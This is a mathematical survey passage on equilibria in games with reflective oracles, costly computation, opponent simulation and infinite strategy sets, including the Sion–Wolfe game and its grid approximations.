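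Mᵢ may call the oracle about itself, which would make the payoff of action 1 depend on the player's own choice. A program that makes the same query twice also needs two independent draws. To solve both problems, the construction gives every main player B copies, which must choose action 1 with the same probability as the main player. An auxiliary player enforces this on each copy. If the main player chooses 1 with probability x and the copy with probability c, the auxiliary player expects c(1 − x) from one action and x(1 − c) from the other. The copy wants to match the auxiliary player's action, as in Matching Pennies. If c differed from x, the auxiliary player would strictly prefer one action and the copy would switch to match it. Either the copy's new probability would equal x, or the auxiliary player would then want to switch, so c must equal x in equilibrium.

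This takes n(2B + 1) players in total, so the liar program needs three and the program that makes the same query twice needs five. In the liar program's game, the main player gets 1/2 from action 0, while action 1 gives 1 if the copy chooses 0 and 0 otherwise. If the copy chooses 1 with probability x, action 1 is worth 1 − x on average, so the equilibrium is x = 1/2.

Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will also find the oracle's answers to a finite set of queries of this kind. Conversely, any algorithm that finds the oracle's answers will also find Nash equilibria of games between agents that use the oracle, so answering even a finite set of queries can be as hard as finding an equilibrium.

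### One oracle for everyone

The two-road game has three equilibria, and different reflective oracles lead to different ones. One oracle returns 1 (bridge) to driver A and 0 to driver B, another does the reverse, and a third returns 1 to each driver with probability 3/4. If both drivers run the same program and send the same query, only the third equilibrium is possible, because both calls must then have the same probability of returning 1.

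The drivers' programs don't determine which oracle each driver has. Suppose A has the oracle that gives A the bridge, and B has the one that gives B the bridge. Each driver predicts that the other will take the ring road, so both take the bridge and get 1 instead of the 5 they expected. Both oracles are reflective, but each is wrong about the driver who uses the other oracle.

The oracle therefore not only predicts but also selects a fixed point that all the players know, as Wyeth and colleagues describe it. They find it hard to justify assuming that everyone uses the same oracle, but suggest that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. *Confusions re* also notes that the choice of oracle determines the equilibrium.

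Like Kakutani's theorem, the construction doesn't explain why an indifferent driver should take the bridge with probability exactly 3/4. The oracle supplies that probability only because the oracle is defined to be consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues make the more modest claim that players no longer need a special place in the theory, and the construction does achieve this. A game normally comes with a list of its players, but an agent with an oracle can treat the other players as ordinary parts of its environment.

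### Choosing a better equilibrium

Since the oracle selects the equilibrium, we could choose an oracle that selects a good one. This doesn't help in games whose only equilibrium is bad, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so agents that give best responses defect under every reflective oracle.

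One proposal keeps the oracle and changes the agents. Each agent uses the oracle to estimate both players' probabilities to within a small error δ. If some small shift in both strategies would benefit both players, the agent makes its part of the shift with a probability ε much larger than δ, and otherwise plays as predicted. A prediction is therefore consistent only if no such shift exists, because otherwise the agents would depart from it by more than the error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the consistent predictions are very close to Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

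This agent is easy to exploit. If the other player always defects, the only consistent outcome is for the agent to cooperate, since any other outcome could be improved for both players. A revised version first checks whether it is getting less than it could guarantee itself, and defects if so. Two copies of the revised version reach a nearly Pareto-optimal outcome that is no worse for either than mutual defection. An agent can also demand a larger share, but two agents whose demands are incompatible will both defect.

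The method also works only through small shifts. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone or catch a stag together. If both are hunting hares, a slight increase in their chance of hunting the stag makes both worse off. They can therefore stay at the worse equilibrium, even though a large joint shift would help them.

Another proposal, the cooperative oracle, changes how the oracle is chosen. An agent is a pair of programs, one that produces its strategy, which doesn't have to be a best response, and one that computes its payoff. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with the same probability as the other, every shared probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and a cooperative oracle selects 1.

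Defining the best fixed point takes care because the same oracle serves every possible agent. For any group of players, there is another agent with the opposite interests, such as a jailer who wants both prisoners to serve as long as possible. If the jailer counts, every outcome is Pareto optimal, because anything that helps the prisoners hurts the jailer. The proposed definition is therefore meant to exclude agents who care about a game but can't influence it, based on which programs query which others. For ordinary finite games with continuous response rules, the claimed result is that a cooperative oracle can select any fixed point that is Pareto optimal among the fixed points.

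The oracle can select only among the fixed points that the players' rules allow. If player A copies player B's probability of cooperating, and B always cooperates slightly less than A, the only fixed point is mutual defection.

*Confusions re* makes the more basic objection that an agent is just its strategy, and the payoff program attached to it may have no effect on what it does. A cooperative oracle nevertheless relies on these payoffs. If we relabel the two players who copy each other's probabilities as preferring mutual defection, their strategies don't change, but the oracle now makes them defect. A designer could also try to steer the oracle by attaching a false payoff to a program.

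The objection does not apply to the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues, whose payoffs determine their actions through E. One commenter on the essay agrees that the unused payoff functions are a flaw but still favours reflective oracles.

### What a computer can approximate

The existence proof gives no way to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means an ordinary program can produce, for each query, a sequence of guesses that converges to the oracle's probability of answering 1. The guesses come with no indication of how close they are to that probability.

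The program searches through tables of trial answers. At stage k, a table covers the first k queries in a fixed list, and each entry is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The search runs each program in these queries for k steps using the trial answers, with a small allowance for rounding, and adds up the probability of each output so far. The entry for (M, p) must be 1 if M has returned 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M has returned 0 with probability above 1 − p. When a table passes this check, the search extends it to stage k + 1, where each old entry may change by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no extension passes, the search backtracks.

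For the liar program, an entry of 0 passes the check only until k is large enough for the program to finish and return 1. An entry of 1 similarly fails, so only entries close to 1/2 keep passing.

A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives a table that passes at every stage, so the search can always continue. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search changes each stage's table only finitely many times, and the sequence of tables converges to a reflective oracle.

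Limit-computability also shows that a program can't rely on reflective oracles in general to decide which programs halt. If it could, it would be able to calculate the answers of the limit-computable oracle to any precision. A new liar could then calculate the answer about itself instead of calling the oracle, and do the opposite. This liar would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to give a fixed answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

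Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle may assign any probabilities to the outputs of a program that never stops. Some oracles therefore assign probabilities that no computer could approximate.

Researchers disagree about how much practical value this has. The idea has also been applied to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* explains that AIXI can't accurately model another AIXI as an opponent, but a version with a reflective oracle can. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this version excellent and perhaps underappreciated, because it is limit-computable and so has an algorithm that can stop at any time and return its best answer so far. Leike and colleagues also describe the algorithm this way, but add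 that nobody knows how long it has to run before its answer is close. They call their own results "purely theoretical".

If two agents ran this search but listed the queries in different orders, their searches could converge to different oracles, and they could end up on the bridge together. Even with the same list, they might stop at different stages and use different tables. To coordinate, they would have to agree on the search procedure and the stopping time in advance, while keeping their random draws separate.

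### A smoothed oracle

A reflective oracle's answer jumps from 0 to 1 as M's probability passes p. The following derivation, which is original to this text, replaces the jump with a logistic curve. Suppose the oracle answers 1 to (M, p) with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−κ(eval(M) − p))),

where κ is a positive number and eval(M) is the probability that M returns 1. For the agent A = O(E, 1/2), eval(E) is (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2, so eval(E) − 1/2 is (U₁ − U₀)/2. The agent therefore takes action 1 with probability

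1 / (1 + exp(−(κ/2)(U₁ − U₀))).

This is a logit response with precision λ = κ/2. If every player is such an agent, their probabilities form a logit equilibrium.

The precision applies to the rescaled payoffs. In the asymmetric Matching Pennies game, dividing both players' payoffs by 4 puts them between 0 and 1. κ = 8 then corresponds to λ = 1 in the original units, and Row plays Heads with probability 0.72 and Column with probability 0.39, as before. Dividing only Row's payoffs by 4 would make Row less precise than Column in the original units.

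A smoothed oracle exists for every κ. In the existence proof, the logistic formula replaces the three rules for query′, and 1/2 can replace the arbitrary value for a program that stops with an invalid output. The map φ then gives a single response that varies continuously with the pair (query, eval), so the infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's theorem is enough. Because the set of pairs is compact, some sequence of these oracles with κ going to infinity converges. If the limit of eval(M) is above p, then κ(eval(M) − p) goes to infinity along the sequence and the answer converges to 1. If the limit is below p, the answer converges to 0. The limit of the sequence is therefore a reflective oracle, which gives a second proof that reflective oracles exist.

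For the ordinary liar, the oracle still answers 1 half the time at every κ. For the liar with threshold 0.25, the probability differs from the exact oracle's. With κ = 10, the oracle answers 1 with probability about 0.68 instead of 0.75, so the program returns 1 with probability about 0.32.

A program can average out the smoothed oracle's errors by repeating the query. An agent that makes three calls and follows the majority responds 1.5 times as steeply near indifference, as if its precision were 0.75κ, so λ = κ/2 applies only to agents that call the oracle once. More calls make the response steeper still, but any program that makes a bounded number of calls responds continuously, so it can't bring back the jump.

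Smoothing can also remove the need for a shared oracle. In the two-road game, dividing the payoffs by 5 makes the drivers' precision κ/10 in the original units. When that precision is below about 1.07 (κ below about 10.7), the game has only one logit equilibrium, so any two smoothed oracles with the same κ give the drivers the same answers. The drivers can then use separate oracles and still predict each other's probabilities correctly, although both sometimes take the bridge. Above that value, the game again has three equilibria, and the drivers need a common oracle to settle on the same one.

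## Rock-paper-scissors when randomising has a cost

Every equilibrium so far relies on the assumption that players can randomise without lowering their payoffs. In practice, a program needs a source of random bits and time to process them, and people find it hard to act randomly. If randomising lowers players' payoffs, even rock-paper-scissors can lack an equilibrium.

### Programs that pay for computation

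Halpern and Pass proposed a model of such players, called a machine game, in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) and developed it further in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014). Each player chooses a program, formally a Turing machine, to play on their behalf. The program reads the player's private information, if any, and any number of random bits, then outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to the program and the input it has read. This number can represent running time, memory, program length or the effort of replacing a program the player already has. Each player's payoff depends on the actions and on the complexity of everyone's programs, so a player may care only about being faster than a rival. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another program.

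Running a program lowers a player's payoff, but choosing one does not. The model assumes that players already know how much each program would lower their payoff and which one is best against the others.

The cost of computation can matter even with one player. Suppose you are asked whether a large odd number is prime. You get $2 for a correct answer, lose $1,000 for a wrong one, and get $1 if you decline to answer. You should always work out the answer if computation is free, but if it isn't, you should decline once the number is so large that the calculation costs more than the extra dollar.

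### Why no equilibrium exists

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. Halpern and Pass give deterministic programs a complexity of 1 and randomising programs a complexity of 2, and subtract the complexity from the player's payoff. Only the difference between the two complexities matters, so we can instead subtract 0 for deterministic programs and c for randomising ones, where c is 1 in their example.

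If a player's program randomises, at least one single action does as well as the mixture before the charge c for randomising is subtracted. A program that always plays that action avoids the charge, so neither player can be randomising in equilibrium. If both programs are deterministic, at least one player isn't winning and can do better by switching to the action that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium for any positive c.

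Nash's proof requires every mixture of best responses to be a best response. That condition fails here, though his others still hold. Against an opponent who plays all three actions equally often, rock, paper and scissors each earn 0, but any mixture of them earns −c. The set of best responses is therefore three isolated points, so it is not convex.

The penalty for randomising breaks convexity because it doesn't depend on how much a player randomises. A program that plays paper one time in a billion, and rock otherwise, loses the full c. A player's expected payoff is therefore not linear in its own probabilities.

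*Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) describes a similar problem that doesn't involve computation. Like the risk-averse players discussed earlier, players whose preferences violate the independence axiom, which makes expected payoff linear in probabilities, may be unwilling to randomise. This can leave a game with no Nash equilibrium. Crawford proposed an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which a player can be less uncertain about their own choice than the other players are. In rock-paper-scissors, each player could pick an action while believing that the opponent is equally likely to play any of the three. Every action is a best response to that belief, so neither player has to randomise.

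*Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (2020) draws the same distinction for players who follow prospect theory, a psychological model in which people give distorted weights to probabilities. An equilibrium may not exist if these players have to randomise deliberately and predict each other's strategies exactly, but one always exists if they choose single actions and only their beliefs are probabilistic.

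Programs that can read each other's source code can't have an equilibrium in beliefs here, because each could see which action the other plays. But suppose the opponent's program is drawn at random from a population in which a third of the programs play each action. A player who knows these proportions, but not which program was drawn, gives each action a probability of one third, as the equilibrium requires. Only the draw is random, and it doesn't reduce either player's payoff.

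### Fractions that coins can't produce

Halpern and Pass also describe a version with no direct penalty for randomising. The first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty, any further steps reduce a player's payoff, and the only source of randomness is a fair coin.

A program that always stops within T steps can use at most T coin tosses, which have 2ᵀ equally likely outcomes. If it plays rock after m of these outcomes, the probability of rock is m/2ᵀ. This can't equal 1/3, because no power of 2 is divisible by 3.

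A program without a time limit can play each action with probability exactly 1/3. It tosses a fair coin twice and plays rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads. After two tails it starts again. This takes fewer than three tosses on average, but it has some chance of running past any given number of steps.

In equilibrium, neither program could have a positive probability of running past 10,000 steps, because some deterministic program would do at least as well for free. Both players would therefore be using free programs that are best responses to each other in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The only equilibrium of that game has both players choosing each action with probability 1/3. Free programs can't do this, because they can produce only a finite set of probabilities, which doesn't include 1/3.

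Under this rule, whether a game still has an equilibrium depends on the probabilities its players must use. Ordinary Matching Pennies still has one because a single coin toss gives the required probability of 1/2, but the Holmes and Moriarty game does not, because it requires probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

A fixed supply of random bits can also rule out equilibria in repeated games. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011) proves that n rounds of Matching Pennies have no equilibrium if either player has fewer than n random bits. A player who is short of bits is partly predictable, so the opponent can win more than half the rounds on average. But the player who is short of bits also has a deterministic reply that wins at least half the rounds on average, so one of them can always gain by switching. Here the set of available strategies is itself not convex, because a mixture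 of two strategies may need more bits than either one.

### When randomising is free

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising is free, even if other computation is not. Their theorem has four conditions:

- There is a finite set of deterministic programs.
- Players may also use any program that first selects one of these at random, by a computable procedure, and then runs it. The selection is free, so the player pays only for the program that runs.
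- Each player's private information has finitely many possible values.
- The game is computable, meaning that a program can calculate its payoffs and probabilities to any desired precision.

The proof begins by treating each deterministic program as an action in an ordinary finite game, with the running costs included in the payoffs. By Nash's theorem, this game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

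A program must also be able to produce the equilibrium probabilities. Nash showed that in some games with rational payoffs, every equilibrium has irrational probabilities, and some irrational numbers are not computable. But the conditions for an equilibrium are a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities with computable coefficients. By a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg, if such a list has a solution in the real numbers, it also has one in the computable numbers. So at least one equilibrium has computable probabilities.

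To sample from these probabilities, the program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment for each deterministic program, with lengths equal to the probabilities. It then generates a random binary fraction one digit at a time until the digits determine which segment contains the number. For three segments of length 1/3, this takes three digits on average. The program stops with probability 1, but it can exceed any fixed time limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version with 10,000 free steps, where a long selection lowers the payoff.

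For an approximate equilibrium, Halpern and Pass need only randomisation that runs in polynomial time to be free.

### Approximate and smoothed equilibria

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. If randomising costs c and both players play the three actions equally often, each earns −c on average. Either could average 0 by always playing rock instead. The most either can gain by switching is therefore c, so uniform play is a c-equilibrium.

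No other profile does better if c is at most 1. Any player who randomises has a regret of at least c, because they could save c by not randomising. If neither player randomises, a player who isn't winning can gain at least 1 by switching to the action that beats their opponent's.

In the version with free steps, the regret can be far smaller. If each toss takes one step, a program can repeat the two-toss procedure up to 5,000 times and play rock if every attempt fails. The opponent could exploit the slight excess of rock by always playing paper, but would gain less than 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ per game.

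Halpern and Pass use machine games to explain why players might stay at an ε-equilibrium. If the game subtracts more than ε from a player's payoff for switching programs, the ε-equilibrium becomes an exact equilibrium. This could apply when someone has published a good program and writing a different one would take work.

Smoothing can also restore an exact equilibrium. The following calculation is original to this text. Give each player the bonus from the entropy form of the logit rule, so that a mixed strategy p earns its expected payoff plus H(p)/λ, minus c if it randomises. Against an opponent who plays uniformly, every strategy has an expected payoff of 0. A deterministic strategy has no entropy, so its total is 0. Among randomising strategies, uniform play has the highest entropy, ln 3, so the best total is (ln 3)/λ − c. Uniform play is therefore a best response to itself exactly when

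λ ≤ (ln 3)/c.

An equilibrium requires λ to be at most about 1.10 when c = 1, and at most about 11 when c = 0.1. Above the threshold, the game has no equilibrium. The bonus for randomising is at most (ln 3)/λ, which is then less than c, so a deterministic program earns a higher payoff than any mixture, whatever the opponent does. A small amount of smoothing therefore doesn't give the game an equilibrium.

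This result depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from private payoff shocks, as in the other derivation of the logit rule, a player who knows their shocks chooses deterministically and never incurs c. If both players respond this way, uniform play is an equilibrium for every finite λ and every c. The two derivations therefore give the same behaviour only when randomising has no cost.

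### Paying to simulate the opponent

A penalty for predicting the opponent does not cause the same problem. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can accept a penalty to simulate the other, learn exactly what action they will take, and best-respond. The other player can't simulate back or tell whether a simulation is taking place, so the endless mutual simulation of Matching Pennies doesn't arise.

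In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI system manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts the company and the AI cooperates, each side makes $25,000. If the AI defects, the company takes all the money. Alice can also pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and then trust it only if it will cooperate. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
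|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Simulation adds one row to the table. The game is still finite, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Alice is charged for simulating, not for randomising, so if she simulates with probability 1/2, she pays $3,500 on average. Expected payoffs therefore remain linear in the probabilities, and a mixture of best responses is still a best response.

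Without the third row, which lets Alice simulate the AI, she walks out in every equilibrium. With it, there is also an equilibrium in which the AI defects with probability 0.07, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. If the AI defects with probability d, trusting blindly is worth 25 − 125d to Alice and simulating is worth 18 − 25d. Both equal 16.25 at d = 0.07, so she is indifferent between them. The company is indifferent too, because defecting earns it 150/6 = 25 on average, the same as cooperating.

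Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever the simulator simulates with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the value of the information gained must equal the cost of simulating. Here the information saves Alice 100 whenever the AI defects, so it is worth 100d, and d must be 0.07 when the cost is 7. If the cost falls to 3, d falls to 0.03, but Alice still simulates with probability 5/6 because the company's payoffs haven't changed. More generally, the cost has finitely many breakpoints, and between them the players can follow an equilibrium in which the simulator's strategy stays fixed and the other player's changes linearly with the cost, so lowering the cost need not lead to more simulation.

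If simulating the other player lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, the option to simulate adds an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games simulation can do harm, and in zero-sum games it can help only the simulator. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player can simulate the other and doing so lowers their payoff by less than 1, there is an equilibrium in which that player always simulates and always wins.

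Easy simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two partners can start a profitable business, and one of them will then protect the profits with a password. If the second partner could easily simulate the first's choice of password, the second would steal the money, so the first would refuse to start the business.

Adding simulation can make equilibria easier to find. If the payoffs have no special coincidences and simulating lowers a player's payoff only slightly, each player uses at most two actions in any equilibrium, and an algorithm can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. But with specially chosen payoffs, a game with simulation can be as hard to solve as any other game of similar size.

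### Simulation that can't predict the random draw

These results assume that a simulation reveals the outcome of any random draw. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies simulations that reveal only the probabilities. Alice now faces a robot that Bob chose to play for him. In rock-paper-scissors, Alice learns nothing useful by simulating a robot that randomises uniformly. But if Bob randomly picks among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, she can learn the chosen robot's action by simulating it.

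Bob can choose a robot with any probabilities, so he has infinitely many strategies. An equilibrium still exists, because every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium here. If Bob always submits the robot with his equilibrium probabilities, Alice already knows them and gains nothing by simulating it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that a finite set of robots is enough to reproduce every pair of equilibrium payoffs, if Alice breaks ties in Bob's favour.

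This weaker kind of simulation doesn't help in the basic trust game. In their version, both players get 20 if Alice trusts and Bob's robot cooperates. If she trusts and it defects, Alice gets −100 and Bob gets 100. A robot that always cooperates isn't stable, because Bob could submit one that cooperates 99% of the time and Alice would still trust it after simulating. Bob can keep lowering the rate to 100/120, or about 83%, where Alice's expected payoff from trusting is zero. She then can't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and the only equilibrium outcome is that she walks out.

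Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Partial trust gives each player 10 if the robot cooperates, and gives Alice −25 and Bob 25 if it defects. Bob now has a reason not to lower the robot's cooperation rate below 75/85, or about 88%, because Alice would then switch from full to partial trust. If a simulation costs 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits a robot with this cooperation rate 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 0.31 and otherwise gives partial trust. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2, while both would get 0 without simulation.

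Unpredictable randomness can also benefit both players when cooperation depends on privacy. In the password example, if one partner generates the password at random and a simulation reveals only the probabilities, simulating that partner doesn't help the other guess the password, and the business can go ahead.

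## Games with infinitely many strategies

Nash's theorem applies when each player has finitely many actions. If players have infinitely many actions, a game may have no equilibrium, even when they can randomize freely and doing so doesn't lower their payoffs.

### Naming the larger number

Two players each name a positive integer. The player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and equal numbers are a draw. Abraham Wald described this game in 1945, as Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) recount in *All Games Have Equilibria*.

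There is no equilibrium in pure strategies, because a player who isn't winning can always name a higher number. There is none in mixed strategies either. The probabilities in any mixed strategy add up to 1, so some number n exceeds the opponent's number at least 99% of the time. Naming n therefore gives an expected payoff of at least 0.98, and a larger n brings this as close to 1 as the player likes. In an equilibrium, both players would have to earn 1, but their payoffs always add up to 0.

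No best response exists in this game, so regret means the least upper bound on what a player could gain by switching strategies. The two players' regrets always add up to 2, so at least one player has a regret of 1 or more. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

The set of integers is not compact, because the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on doesn't approach any integer. If the rules cap the numbers at 1,000, the game has an equilibrium in which both players name 1,000.

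Players who submit programs also choose from an infinite set. If each program prints a number and there is no limit on program length, they are playing Wald's game. With a limit of a million characters, there are finitely many programs, and in equilibrium both players submit one that prints the largest possible number. However, no general method can identify such a program. Halpern and Pass's existence theorem for machine games avoids the problem of infinite sets by assuming a finite set of deterministic programs.

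A recent theorem by Ron Holzman, cited in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026), covers two-player games in which every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other. The players' best guarantees coincide in such a game, and in every smaller game made by removing some of the players' actions, if and only if none of these games is a copy of a larger-number game.

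### A game on the unit square

In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game with compact action sets and no equilibrium. The maximiser picks a number x from 0 to 1, and the minimiser picks a number y from the same interval. The maximiser's payoff is

- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,
- 1 otherwise.

The minimiser's payoff is the negative of this, so the minimiser wants to exceed x by less than 1/2.

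Sion and Wolfe gave the game a military interpretation. Two commanders each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and the minimiser already has an extra half unit on the second. The maximiser sends x to the first battlefield, the minimiser sends y, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. The minimiser does best by winning both, which happens exactly when y lies strictly between x and x + 1/2.

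The maximiser can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3 by playing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. If y is strictly between 0 and 1/2, or strictly between 1/2 and 1, two of these choices win and one loses. If y is 1/2 or 1, one wins and two draw. If y is 0, two win and one draws, so the expected payoff is 2/3.

No strategy guarantees the maximiser more than 1/3. Let A be the probability that x is below 1/2. If the minimiser plays y = 1, the maximiser can win only when x is below 1/2, so the expected payoff is at most A. If the minimiser instead plays a number just below 1/2, the minimiser wins against every smaller x and loses to every larger one. As this number approaches 1/2, the probability that x is smaller approaches A, so the minimiser can bring the expected payoff as close as desired to (1 − A) − A = 1 − 2A. Since A and 1 − 2A can't both exceed 1/3, one of these replies holds the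 maximiser to about 1/3 or less.

The minimiser can hold the maximiser to 3/7 by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The maximiser's best replies are 0, 1 and any number strictly between 1/4 and 1/2, and each earns 3/7.

The minimiser can't do better than 3/7 either. If the maximiser knows the minimiser's strategy, they can play 0 with probability 2/7, a number c just below 1/2 with probability 1/7, and 1 with probability 4/7. The expected payoff is then 3/7 if 0 < y < c, y = 1/2 or y = 1. It falls below 3/7 only if c ≤ y < 1/2. By choosing c close enough to 1/2, the maximiser can make the probability that y lies in this range as small as desired.

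A player who knew the other's probabilities would want to pick a number closer to 1/2 than almost any number the other might draw. The players can't both do this, so no pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium.

The gap between 1/3 and 3/7 also rules out ε-equilibria for every ε below 1/21. If the expected payoff is u, the maximiser's regret is at least 3/7 − u and the minimiser's is at least u − 1/3. The two regrets sum to at least 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, so at least one player's regret is 1/21 or more. A 1/21-equilibrium does exist. If the minimiser plays the strategy above and the maximiser plays 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, the expected payoff is 8/21 and each player's regret is 1/21.

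### Where continuity fails

If both players have to choose multiples of 1/8, the game is finite, so it has an equilibrium. Aspect and Ewerhart show that the maximiser plays 0, 3/8 and 1, the minimiser plays 3/8, 1/2 and 1, and both use the probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5 respectively. The maximiser's expected payoff is 2/5.

With multiples of 1/16, the solution is the same except that 7/16 replaces 3/8. As the grid gets finer, the grid point just below 1/2 approaches 1/2. In the limit, the maximiser plays 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and the minimiser plays 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5.

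This limit is not an equilibrium. On every grid, playing x = 0 earned the maximiser 2/5, but against the limit strategy it earns 3/5, because the minimiser's number just below 1/2 has been replaced by 1/2 itself, which only draws with 0 instead of beating it. The expected payoffs therefore do not converge to the payoff at the limit, even though the probabilities converge. The proof of Nash's theorem used the continuity of expected payoffs to establish the closed-graph condition, so that step fails here.

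Small changes to the rules give the game an equilibrium, but the equilibrium payoff depends on the change. The table shows some of the cases that Aspect and Ewerhart solved.

| Version of the game | Maximiser's equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|
| Both players use a grid with an even number of intervals | 2/5 |
| Both players use a grid with an odd number of intervals | 3/7 |
| Only the maximiser has to use an even grid | 1/3 |
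| Only the minimiser has to use an even grid | 3/7 |
| No grid, but the 1/2 in the payoff rule is slightly larger | 1/3 |
| No grid, but the 1/2 in the payoff rule is slightly smaller | 1/2 |

The last payoff lies outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7, so solving a similar game doesn't give bounds for the original one. Two programs that store numbers to the same finite precision play on a grid, so they have an equilibrium, but their expected payoffs may depend on whether the grid includes 1/2.

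### Conditions on the payoffs

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game with finitely many players has a mixed equilibrium if the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. His proof extends Kakutani's theorem to the infinite-dimensional set of probability distributions over actions. Under these conditions, expected payoffs converge whenever the distributions do, so the best-response map has a closed graph.

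If the jumps in the Sion–Wolfe payoffs were replaced with ramps, however steep, the game would satisfy the conditions of Glicksberg's theorem. But the theorem does not cover games in which an arbitrarily small change in strategy can decide the winner, including most auctions and many models of price competition.

Some of these games have equilibria. Hilhorst and Appert-Rolland (2018), in *Mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium for a discontinuous symmetric N-player game*, study a duel that Melvin Dresher devised in 1961. Each of two players chooses a risk x from 0 to 1 and is out of the game with probability x. If only one player survives, that player wins. If both survive, the one who took the larger risk wins, and if neither does, the winner is chosen at random. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because a player could always take a slightly larger risk than the other. But it has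 a mixed equilibrium in which both players draw x from the density 1/(4(1 − x)³) between 0 and 2/3. Against an opponent who does this, every risk in that range gives an expected payoff of 0, and every larger risk gives less. Payoffs jump when the two risks are equal, but this doesn't affect the expected payoffs because ties have probability zero.

Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition called better-reply security. It concerns the limits that payoffs can approach as strategies approach a profile that is not an equilibrium. For every such profile and every such set of limiting payoffs, some player must have a strategy that earns strictly more than their own limiting payoff, even if the others deviate slightly from the profile. A game that meets this condition has an equilibrium if the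 strategy sets are compact and convex and each player's payoff is quasiconcave in their own strategy, meaning that a strategy between two others is never worse than both. Expected payoffs are always quasiconcave in a player's own mixed strategy.

The Sion–Wolfe game fails the condition at the limit of the grid equilibria, where the limiting payoff is 2/5. The maximiser could earn 3/5 there by playing 0, but if the minimiser moves from 1/2 to just below it, playing 0 earns only 1/5. The maximiser can secure at most 2/5 against such small moves, and the minimiser can't secure a result below 2/5.

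Reny notes that better-reply security holds in many economic games. Khan and colleagues object that such conditions exclude the games where the jumps matter most. Better-reply security can also be hard to check for mixed strategies.

Changing the payoff at a single point can create an equilibrium. In *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, Boudreau and Schwartz (2019) changed the payoff at x = 1, y = 0 from 1 to 0 and left the rest of the game as it was. The changed game has an equilibrium in which both players choose 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability, and the maximiser's expected payoff is 1/3. The change lets the minimiser draw against x = 1 by playing y = 0 as well as y = 1.

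Boudreau and Schwartz attribute this to uniform payoff security, a condition that is stricter than Reny's but easier to check. It requires that, for every action, a player has some replacement that does nearly as well against each opposing action and everything close to it. Their modified game still fails this condition. The minimiser's y = 1 is the only y that beats every x strictly between 1/2 and 1, so only y = 1 could serve as its own replacement. But it draws with x = 1/2 and loses to any x slightly below 1/2. Checking each player's replies confirms that the equilibrium is correct, but uniform payoff security doesn't explain it.

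### Letting the equilibrium choose the tie-breaking rule

*Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of how the tie-breaking rule can determine whether a pure equilibrium exists. Alice and Bob bid for an item worth 1 to Alice and 2 to Bob. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If Bob wins ties, both bidding 1 is an equilibrium. If Alice wins ties, there is no pure equilibrium, because whenever Bob outbids Alice, he would do better to outbid her by less. Even then, for any small ε, a bid of 1 by Alice and 1 + ε by Bob is an ε-equilibrium.

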